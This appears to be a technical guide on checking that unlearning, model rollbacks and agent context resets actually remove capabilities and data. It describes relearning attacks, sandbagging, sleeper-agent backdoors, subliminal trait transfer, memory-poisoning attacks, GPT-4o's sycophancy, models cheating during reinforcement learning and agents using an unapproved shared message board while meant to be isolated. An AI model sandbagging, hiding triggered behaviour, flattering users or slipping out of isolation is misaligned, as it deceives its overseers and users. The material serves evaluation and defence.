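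The absolute amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the capability also matters. If 100 examples are enough to teach the capability to a model that never had it, even complete removal gives little protection against anyone who can fine-tune the model.

Deeb and Roger point out that counting the steps a model needs to relearn something requires a baseline, because otherwise nobody can say whether 50 steps is few or many. Some unlearning methods also make fine-tuning slower without removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, and overcame the slowdown by trying many training settings. The unlearned model then scored as well as the original after the same training.

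The measured effort needed to restore the capability is only an upper limit, because a more skilful tester may find a way that takes less. The tester should put as much work into finding good settings for the unlearned model as an attacker would, and should do the same for the never-trained model so that the comparison is fair.

Tests also need to cover several levels of effort. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) used a method designed to resist relearning to remove deceptive behaviour from two models. After further training on ten examples of the behaviour, about 4% of one model's answers to new questions were deceptive. After 25 examples, the figure was about 85%. A tester who stopped at ten would have called the method robust, although an attacker could collect the other fifteen in an afternoon. For the second model, the figure after 25 examples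 was about 24%. Teaching a simple behaviour to a model that never had it may not take many more examples, so these figures also need to be compared with results from such a model.

*BLADE* (2026) reports that its method, which did very well on TOFU's ordinary tests, does worse after the unlearned model is fine-tuned on the forget set for one full pass. A model never trained on the forget set would also learn something from that pass, so the result counts against the method only to the extent that the unlearned model learns more.

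### Defences that raise the cost

Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that the image classifiers that relearned most easily had barely moved from the original. They measured this as the distance between the two sets of weights:

distance = √(sum of the squared changes in all the weights)

Unlearning methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. The researchers therefore tried adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning on the retain set. They also tried directly rewarding the model for moving its weights further. Both approaches made relearning much harder, but the most resistant classifiers were the least accurate on ordinary pictures.

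Distance alone can mislead, because random damage also moves the weights a long way. Chen and colleagues compared two methods that set selected weights to zero, and the one that moved the weights slightly further allowed more than twice as much recovery. When they excluded the language models made with their own method, distance predicted resistance to recovery poorly across the rest (a rank correlation of −0.10, where −1 would be perfect).

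A better predictor was whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set (−0.74). This makes sense because fine-tuning on retained text hardly moves weights that this text doesn't use. The paper's method targets such weights. Its strongest form left the small Llama model at 0.104 after the mixed training, close to the never-trained model's 0.071, but the model's general usefulness score fell to 0.38, against the never-trained model's 0.60.

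Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the fragility by looking at activations. A model's activations vary a great deal in a few directions and only slightly in many others. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. With some simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of a change that relearning undoes:

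share undone ≈ 1 − e^(−cvT)

Here v is how much the activations vary in that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If ten steps undo 90% of a change in a dominant direction, they undo only about 2% of a change in a direction with a hundredth of the variation. An attacker would need about 1,000 steps to undo 90% of the second change.

Xiao and colleagues therefore aim unlearning at the minor directions and test the result by training on four-fifths of the forgotten facts. The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP's cyber-security questions. Retraining raised the score of a model unlearned with RMU from 28.7% to 54.6%, but raised that of their best combination from 25.9% to only 31.6%. The latter model scored 64.7% on MMLU, almost the same as the original's 65.1%, so its resistance to retraining didn't come with general damage.

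Much of that resistance came from an older technique, CIR, which filters the dominant directions out of each training update. After relearning, the same base method scored 55.8% with neither technique, 52.0% with only the new one, 37.2% with only CIR and 31.6% with both. Adding the new technique to CIR cut the gain during relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7, but lowered the final score by only 5.6 points. The gain shrank more than the final score because the model with only CIR started at 20.2%, below the level of guessing. Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether quantisation undoes the unlearning.

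A model can also resist relearning because its general behaviour has broken down. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model. Versions whose internal changes were mostly confined to the forgotten subject regained up to 30 percentage points. Those with large internal changes on general text regained little, because their behaviour had already collapsed. Any claim that a model resists relearning therefore also needs a test of the model's other abilities.

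*Unlearning's Blind Spots* reports that an attacker can restore an erased class to an image classifier with a handful of pictures. It proposes a defence, Spotter, that scrambles the features that images in the class share. As with all these defences, the evidence for Spotter comes mainly from attacks its developers chose. Deeb and Roger's successful attack on RepNoise is a reason to wait for other people to test Spotter before relying on it.

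### Models that score below their ability

A model may also score lower on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate or strategic. A developer who wants to pass a safety test could train a model to fail questions about weapons. A model might also learn to do this without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded low scores on questions that seemed to test dangerous abilities. In either case, a tester who only asks questions can't distinguish the result from successful unlearning.

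Researchers use models with a known hidden ability as positive controls for attempts to restore a capability. A password-locked model, for example, performs well only if the prompt contains a certain password and otherwise answers like a weaker model. Che and colleagues cite work of this kind by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) and Hofstätter and colleagues (2025).

Deeb and Roger built a related control with their random birth years. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birth years until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn the birth years of some people but not others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten people and was 82% on the rest. The forgotten birth years presumably remained in the frozen layers, as in Kaleem's models that hid facts. Retraining on some of the forgotten people quickly brought accuracy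 on the other forgotten people back to 83%, far above the 31.2% that a never-trained model reached.

Training on correct answers can reveal an ability that questions miss, because it changes the model's outputs directly and doesn't depend on the model cooperating. Training by reward is less certain to work. The tester lets the model try repeatedly and reinforces its better answers, so the method may fail if the model never produces a right answer during training. It worked on the LUNAR model, raising the share of correct single attempts from 5% to 60%. The reward also carries information about which answers are right, so a never-trained model should go through the same process for comparison.

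Deeb and Roger warn that their test could fail if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, since restoring some facts might not restore the rest. A tester can check for this weakness by running the same attack on a model deliberately built with its knowledge hidden this way.

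## Checking that fine-tuning has been rolled back

Unlike a hospital with a contaminated duodenoscope, a developer can often restore exactly what existed before fine-tuning by loading the saved weights, and a computer can confirm the match in minutes. People also use "rollback" to mean training the unwanted behaviour away, but that produces a new, untried model, which needs the same kinds of test as a model that has undergone unlearning.

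### Checking restored weights with a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, though they could exist in principle, and a file corrupted at random has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching the original's hash.

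The developer computes a hash of the weights when saving them and again after restoring them. If the two hashes match, every weight has its old value. The original hash should be stored where people who can change the weights can't reach it, since otherwise someone could replace both the weights and the hash.

The hashes can differ even when the weights are correct. Saving the same weights in another file format or splitting them across more files changes the hash. Companies also often serve a version with fewer digits per weight. The developer therefore needs hashes of the version the servers load and of the small files that go with it, such as the one that defines how the model divides text into pieces.

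### Which copy to go back to

A matching hash shows that the old model has been restored, but not that it was safe. Training runs usually save many copies, called checkpoints, and the fault may have entered well before anyone noticed it. Tests that the faulty model passed can't show which checkpoints lack the fault. The developer first has to write a test for the fault and confirm that the faulty model, which serves as the positive control, fails it. Without that confirmation, a pass from an earlier checkpoint is weak evidence that the checkpoint lacks the fault.

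### What else has to go back

A service's answers depend on more than the model's weights. Most services put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. If someone rewrote it for the new model, the old weights will run with instructions nobody tested them with. Filters that block bad inputs or outputs can also be a poor match for the old weights if someone tuned them to the new model's mistakes. A routing rule may still send some requests to the withdrawn model.

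Caches are easier to forget. Servers often store the intermediate results for the start of a long prompt to avoid computing them again. Results computed with the withdrawn weights are wrong for the restored weights, so the operator has to clear those results and any stored answers.

A reward model scores answers during training and has no effect on current users. But if a faulty one caused the problem and stays in the training process, the next version will probably learn the same behaviour.

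The operator can confirm what users are getting by having each server compute the hash of the weights it has loaded. The operator can also check from outside, by recording the probabilities the old model gives to each word of some fixed texts before any update, then sending the same texts through every route a customer might use after the rollback. Probabilities are better evidence than answers, because two similar models often write the same answer. The probabilities won't match perfectly even if the weights do, because servers add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they handle together, and each order rounds slightly differently. The operator therefore needs to know how much the old model's results vary between runs.

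### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model is OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, the model then running ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

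On 29 April 2025, whether ChatGPT had been rolled back depended on whether the user had a free or paid account. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes an update that day from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that free users already had the old version and paying users would get it later in the day.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations of behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

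The A/B test could hardly have caught this fault. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI thinks a new training reward based on those same ratings helped cause the sycophancy. A flattering model would probably do well on such a test. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together, so testing them one at a time would not have been enough either.

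Restoring the old version also discarded any improvements in the update, which included changes to memory and fresher data, and it did not change the training process. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback and refining its system prompts. It later said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Neither post gives a hash or a sycophancy score for the restored model, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for what was running. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the main evidence that the previous version was acceptable was presumably people's experience of using it. Their experience was a reasonable basis for an emergency decision, but it shows only that the old version was less sycophantic than the new one.

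### Removing an adapter

Developers often fine-tune without changing the original weights at all. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each large table of weights, W₀, as it was and learns a small correction to add to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

The adapter is a pair of small tables: B, which is tall and narrow, and A, which is short and wide. The rank r is the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A, and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

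If the adapter is still a separate file, the operator can stop loading it and check the hash of the original weights. But developers often merge the adapter into the weights because this makes the model run a little faster. Subtracting the adapter may not restore the original weights exactly, because of rounding errors.

Many models store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The nearest values it can store on either side of 1.0 are 0.99609 and 1.00781. If a weight is 1.0 and the adapter adds 0.003, the sum is rounded back to 1.0, so the adapter has no effect on this weight. Subtracting 0.003 to remove the adapter then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.99609. The removal has introduced an error of about 0.0039, which is larger than the change the adapter would have made.

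The same thing happens to smaller weights, because bfloat16 rounds each number relative to its own size. These errors are probably spread roughly at random across the model, so the model may well behave much like the original. But the hash won't match, so the developer has to go back to testing behaviour. Keeping a copy of the original weights avoids the problem. Doing the arithmetic with more digits makes the errors much smaller, but only if the developer also stores the merged weights with more digits.

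### Training the behaviour away

The best-known evidence that further training can fail comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. The trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains, so a model could be helpful during testing and harmful in use. The hidden behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their trigger, and so at hiding the behaviour.

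Those backdoors were deliberate, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible but not how often it happens by accident. The first results on accidental faults were more encouraging. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code also made it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reversed most of this effect with about 120 examples of secure code, which cut the misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%.

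Even so, on a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour in the retrained models had not fully returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the wider misbehaviour, while training on the original subject does more to reverse it.

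Results from 2026 differ on how easily this works. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tried 12 kinds of harmful training followed by 12 kinds of corrective training on three models, and found little misalignment left after most combinations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples erased the misalignment almost at once, but then traced most of this effect to differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. This doesn't show that length explains Wang and colleagues' result, but it is a good reason to match the length and format of the corrective examples to those of the harmful ones.

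*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of harmful and corrective training. One corrective dataset lowered the model's unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, but it had little effect in later rounds, and the score settled at about 0.77. Training on the harmful dataset with the preferred and rejected answers swapped worked best. Even that did not return the model to its starting point, and its general usefulness fell modestly over the five rounds.

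### Behaviour that returns with a cue

A retrained model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles the harmful training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful and harmless answers. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When the researchers used the system prompt to tell it to format its answers as Python strings, as if it were writing code, 0.41% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned, roughly ten times as many as without that instruction. The original GPT-4o gave none.

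With 100 answers per question from each of three models, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. The corrective training had clearly removed most of the problem, but a tester who collected only 100 answers, even with the right cue, would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Mixing good data with the bad in a single round of training hid much more misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned without the coding prompt, compared with 22.3% when it was included. This also matters for choosing a checkpoint, because one already trained on some bad examples could pass every standard test.

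Dubiński and colleagues also describe a more realistic case that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025. Models had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning, and developers then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. The misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents.

Context also matters when developers investigate past misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations of unwanted behaviour by AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which features of the context drove its decisions. Lindsey also reports that a recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so testers may learn less from reading what a model writes.

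A developer who still has the harmful data can copy its format and subject matter into the test questions, but guessing the cue without the data is much harder. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers in the persona of Adolf Hitler, with a system prompt telling it to "adopt an unexpected character", so that the model would not show the persona without that instruction. This mostly worked, but the persona often came back when prompts used the answer format from training, even when the model was instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

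Looking inside the model may help when nobody knows the cue. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they linked to toxic characters in the training text, that separated all their misaligned models from their aligned ones. It became more active even in models whose fine-tuning data was only 5% bad and that scored zero for misalignment on the behavioural test. A developer could compare how active this feature is in the retrained model and the original. The method is less certain to work on a fault that nobody has studied, because the researchers found the feature by starting from behaviour they already knew about.

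The original model is the natural reference for these tests if a copy exists. If the developer wanted to keep part of the fine-tuning, a fairer reference is the original model fine-tuned on only the good data. A relearning test against that reference is also useful.

### Traits passed on through generated data

A withdrawn model may have written some of the text that will train its successor. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on answers written by people "or existing models", and other developers do the same. If the withdrawn model's answers stay in the training data, its faults may return in a later version.

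Removing the obviously bad answers may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In the version that Nief and colleagues describe, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete every reply that contains anything else, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before, although there were no animals in its fine-tuning data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that capabilities and backdoors can also pass between models in this way.

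Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and they gave a mathematical reason. The argument is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On a given piece of text, this changes the teacher's outputs by some amount Δ. One small training step on that text moves the student's weights by s, where

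s · d ≈ η × |Δ|²

Here η is the step size, and s · d is positive when the two movements point partly in the same direction. The right-hand side can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, the argument fails, because the same change in outputs requires a different change in weights.

A more recent paper, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), shows that a shared base model makes the effect stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo ran thousands of trials on small language models and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control student, whose teacher had no such preference. For the students that did, the last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming that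 animal.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

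These students learned from finished text. When students instead learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word, a shared base model gave no consistent advantage. In a set of tests that included larger models, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Developers often use such probabilities to train small models from large ones, so switching to another base model isn't dependable protection.

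Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA because it disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see it after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so the effect probably depends on the model and the settings. Nief's team also found that it depends heavily on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before the training. This makes the effect an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but a tester who left out the system prompt would have missed most of the change.

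Scrambling the data doesn't reliably remove the trait either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only the frequency of each number, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5 to 36% in another.

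Most of these experiments concern a fondness for some animal, and a complex fault like sycophancy may not pass on as easily. Still, the safest course is to discard what the withdrawn model wrote, which is possible only if the developer recorded which model wrote what. If a successor has already trained on that text, testing only for the original fault may miss related traits that the successor also picked up (*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, 2026). For successors trained with LoRA, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* offers a further check that identifies the acquired trait from the adapter, without needing the training data.

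### Evidence to ask for

| Kind of rollback | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Loading saved weights | A matching hash on every server; a test that the faulty model fails and the restored one passes; the versions of the system prompt, adapters, routing rules and filters in use; cleared caches; matching probabilities on fixed texts through every route |
| Unloading a separate adapter | All of the above, with the hash taken from the original weights; confirmation that no server still loads the adapter |
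| Subtracting a merged adapter | A hash that matches the original weights; if it doesn't match, the tests for training the behaviour away |
| Training the behaviour away | Comparison with a reference model on standard questions, on questions that imitate the harmful data and on agent tasks; a relearning test; tests of the model's other abilities |
| Any of these | Correction of the data or reward that caused the fault; a list of the data the withdrawn model wrote or scored, and of every model trained on it |

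## Checking that a context reset has left nothing behind

An assistant's notes can still contain a client's documents after the operator restores its old weights. When an assistant drafts a contract for one company in the morning and one for its competitor in the afternoon, the operator has to check every place where text from the morning might remain.

The problem is largest for agents, which are models with tools to run programs, edit files and send messages. Each tool gives the agent another place to leave something behind.

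### Where an agent keeps what it has picked up

Much of what an agent stores is text the model itself wrote. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code, and a week later it writes a profile entry based on the summary. If the user deletes her message, the summary, the note and the profile entry all remain.

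The table lists the main stores. Products differ, so the last column describes what usually happens. A retrieval index holds each passage as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the system can find related text.

| Store | What clears it | What a "new chat" leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Ending the session and deleting the saved chat | The saved chat, which some assistants can search |
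| Summaries | Deleting them, or rewriting them without the material | All of them |
| Long-term memory | Deleting the entries and everything written from them | All of it |
| Retrieval index | Removing the vectors and rebuilding the index file | All of it |
| Files | Deleting drafts, temporary files and backups, or discarding the disk | All of them |
| Credentials, such as access tokens | Revoking them at the service that issued them | Working access |
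| Running processes | Stopping them and cancelling scheduled jobs | Anything started in the background |
| Prompt cache | Expiry, or clearing by the provider | Cached text, until it expires |
| Accelerator memory, on the graphics processor | Overwriting it between users | Whatever the last program left there |
| Shared services, such as calendars and project trackers | Deleting the entries in each service | All of them |
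| Logs | Deletion by whoever keeps them, and exclusion from training data | All of them |

Deleting information from one of the places an agent stores it seldom deletes it from the others. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store information, reports that ChatGPT users must delete information separately from memory, chat history, files and connected apps. The public documentation gives less detail about text derived from the deleted material. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it removes a message and every message the model derived from it, and finds that current memory designs don't support this.

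Many retrieval indexes only mark a vector as deleted and leave it in the file. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that the content these vectors represent can still be reconstructed.

Shared services are easy to overlook because they are outside the machine the agent runs on. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* described OpenAI agents using an unapproved shared message board when they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

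### Cleaning the environment or rebuilding it

An operator can clean an agent's working environment by deleting what the agent left there, or discard the environment and build a new one from an image. An image is a saved copy of a disk with the operating system, programs and settings already installed. Rebuilding also removes files the operator doesn't know about, which cleaning would miss.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice about storage devices. In its July 2025 draft guidance, NIST prefers erasing a whole device to erasing part of it, because sensitive data may have spilled outside the part being erased.

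Rebuilding is therefore the better default for the machine itself. The operator can check the image with a hash, as a developer checks restored weights. The image has to date from before the agent's first task, since one saved at lunchtime would bring back the morning's drafts with every rebuild. However, rebuilding doesn't clear anything stored outside the machine. If the agent's long-term memory is on another company's servers, the new machine will read the morning's notes as soon as it connects, much as a clean duodenoscope can pick up bacteria in its storage cabinet.

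Discarding the long-term memory is a bigger loss, because an assistant that remembers nothing about its user is less useful. Ameur and colleagues built Linera, a system for deleting only part of that memory. Linera encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying one message's key makes every memory written from that message unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them first.

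Linera also destroys memories that the model wrote with the message in view but that owed nothing to it. If users delete a random share p of all messages, and the model had f messages behind a given memory, then

chance that the memory survives ≈ (1 − p)^f

With 1% of messages deleted, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving. In the main experiment, the average memory was based on 167 messages, directly or through earlier summaries, which gives it a 19% chance. The actual survival rate was higher, about 25%, because the number of messages varied between memories. When the same model wrote its memories from four messages at a time, the share of memories lost on two test conversations fell from 64% to 4%, and the assistant answered questions better. An operator who expects deletion requests should probably set the memory up this way from the start.

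### The checks, in order

The tester first lists every place the agent can write to. Documentation is a good start but may be incomplete. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source memory system for agents, and found that version 2.2.1 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. A tester can find such places by taking snapshots of the files, databases and processes before and after a typical task and examining everything that changed. A record of the agent's network connections will show which outside services it used.

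Next, before the reset, the tester plants markers in the material the agent will work on. A marker is a string that wouldn't turn up by chance, such as an invented name with a five-digit number. The tester should put each marker in an ordinary sentence, so that the model summarises it as it would real material. The tester should also use different markers for the conversation, uploaded files and web pages, to be able to tell how any marker found later got in. While the markers are still in the system, the tester searches for them as a positive control, to confirm that the search can find them.

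After the reset, the tester unpacks any compressed files and searches every store in the inventory. The search has to cover the raw bytes as well as the records the system can read, because deleted database rows often stay in the file until something overwrites them. A person or another model then has to read the surviving records for any mention of each marker's subject.

Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in long conversations, had a small model write the memory, deleted the 35 messages in the ordinary way, and searched for what remained. An exact search of the readable records found 14 of the secrets, and the raw files still contained all 35. Surviving memories mentioned the subjects of 22 secrets, eight of them without the secret number or word. Those eight are weaker leaks, since a note that someone has a new door code doesn't reveal the code, but the subject alone can be sensitive.

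The last check is to give the reset system and a fresh one the same tasks. The fresh system has the same model, image and settings but has never received the morning's material, so it serves the same purpose as a reference model in tests of unlearning. The tester can measure how much the model varies from run to run by comparing two fresh systems.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison on 200 invented secrets. In one version, the agent received the secret, a summary of its records was saved, and the original message was then deleted. In the other, it received a neutral message instead. One direct question recovered 136 of the 200 secrets from the first version and none from the second.

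The summary in that experiment repeated the original text, so the result isn't surprising. In a harder test, the secret appeared only as three parts in separate records, and the agent had a public rule for joining them. Three models put the secret back together in 62 to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, none of them produced the whole secret, but they usually gave the other two parts, which a score that counts only complete answers would miss.

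The study has no version in which the agent kept the original message. A lot of recovery remained after the deletion, but without that positive control we can't tell how much the deletion reduced it.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester plants 20 markers in the morning's contract work. Each is a sentence with an invented fact and a code, such as "The Harrowmere depot closes in March, ref. 58213". After the operator closes the session, clears the notes and deletes the drafts, the tester runs the checks.

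| Check after the reset | Markers found | Missed by the checks above |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search of readable records | 3 | 3 |
| Exact search of raw files | 8 | 5 |
| Reading the surviving records for each fact | 5 | 2 |
| Questions to the reset system | 6 | 1 |

One of the two markers found only by reading had been reworded as "The client is shutting its northern depot in the spring." An exact search for "Harrowmere" or "58213" misses this sentence, but the information would still be useful to the competitor.

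The five markers found only in the raw files never appear in the assistant's answers, because it doesn't read deleted database rows. They matter if someone else could get hold of the disk.

The fresh system answers none of the 20 questions correctly, and the reset one answers six. If both systems were equally likely to answer correctly, all six correct answers would come from the reset one only about 1% of the time. Five of the answers come from records the tester has already found. The sixth has no known source, so the inventory must have missed a store. For example, the assistant may have copied a note into a shared project tracker. A log of what it read before answering should show where the sixth answer came from.

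After fixing these faults, the tester repeats the exercise with new markers. If none of the next 20 survives, the survival rate could still be as high as about 15% by the 3/n rule. The result also applies only to material that enters by the same routes.

### Wrong answers and faulty scoring

An assistant may fail to answer because its search missed a record that is still there. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 456 secrets that a model could also work out from ordinary messages. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse.

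The researchers deleted the messages that stated each secret, along with everything derived from them. They then tested whether the secrets could be recovered, first by asking the assistant in the normal way and then by giving the same model all the surviving related records directly. With a memory system that retrieves whole past sessions, the assistant answered 17 to 29% of the questions correctly, depending on the model. When given the records directly, the same models answered 97 to 99% correctly.

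One model then chose ten more messages to delete for each secret. After those deletions, its assistant answered only 4% of the questions, but the remaining records still held enough information to answer 54%. An operator who checked only by asking the assistant would have thought the clean-up almost complete. The test of the records is harsh, because an outsider wouldn't know which ones to combine, and the researchers designed every secret to leave a trail. Still, a better search tool installed later could find what the current assistant misses.

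Scoring can also hide a leak. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, the Mistral model scored zero, although its replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases. The model was instructed to put the answer in one part of its reply, but the scoring program checked another. Testers should keep the full replies and search them for the markers.

Questioning a reset system can put the secret back, because the system may save its answer to memory. In 76 cases where the model Qwen had revealed a secret, a new session repeated it 64 times if the answer had not been saved and all 76 times if it had. The tester should therefore question a copy of the reset system and then discard the copy.

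### Data left in graphics-processor memory

A graphics processor has small areas of fast memory that programs use while they compute. On 16 January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in *LeftoverLocals* that one program could read what another had left in this memory. The flaw affected some processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination.

On one AMD card, about 181 MB leaked for each question put to a model with seven billion weights, enough to reconstruct the model's reply with high precision, though with some errors. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* reports that the listening program could recover "Facebook" when the model had named a different company. The eavesdropper had to be running a program on the same processor, so the danger was mainly on shared machines.

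AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's fix, an operating mode that prevents programs from running on the graphics processor at the same time and clears the registers between programs. Such clearing is hard to verify. TechRepublic notes that few tools exist for analysing graphics-processor programs, and that programmers have to check that the compiler, which translates their code for the processor, hasn't removed the instructions that clear the memory. A compiler may remove them as unnecessary because the program never uses the cleared memory again.

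### Prompt caches that gave themselves away by timing

A cached prompt is faster to process than a new one. If customers share a cache, one customer can tell from a quick response that another has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caches shared between accounts in September and October 2024. They sent a long prompt of random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and measured how long the reply took to begin. They compared these times with those for entirely new random prompts.

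With 250 measurements of each kind, they looked at the share of replies that had begun by each moment, and found the largest gap D by which the possibly cached prompts were ahead. If caching had no effect, the probability of a gap at least that large would be roughly

p ≈ e^(−250 × D²)

A result counted as evidence of a cache only if p was below one in 100 million, which required a gap of about 27 percentage points. This made a false alarm very unlikely, but the test could have missed a cache that was seldom used or saved little time.

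Researchers detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, including OpenAI, different customers shared a cache for at least one model. They told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. Fahey (2026) writes in *CacheProbe* that most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation, and investigates whether a gateway that forwards many customers' requests through one shared account undoes this protection.

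Reusing a cached prompt doesn't change the model's answers, so a paired comparison of answers would never have revealed this residue. To detect such leaks, operators also need to compare response times.

### Instructions that persist in memory

Agents read documents and web pages written by strangers. If an agent saves a false statement or an instruction from one of these texts to long-term memory, it may act on that content weeks later in an unrelated task. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, models the problem as a chain of sessions, each starting from the memory the previous one left.

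Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether outside material could make assistants save invented facts about their users. The attack succeeded in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. The false memories could stay dormant and reappear in several later conversations. When an assistant retrieved one, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of tests, depending on the model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six kinds of attack on two agents and reports a lower average success rate, about 50%. Researchers designed all these attacks to succeed, so the figures don't measure how often agents pick up bad instructions in ordinary use.

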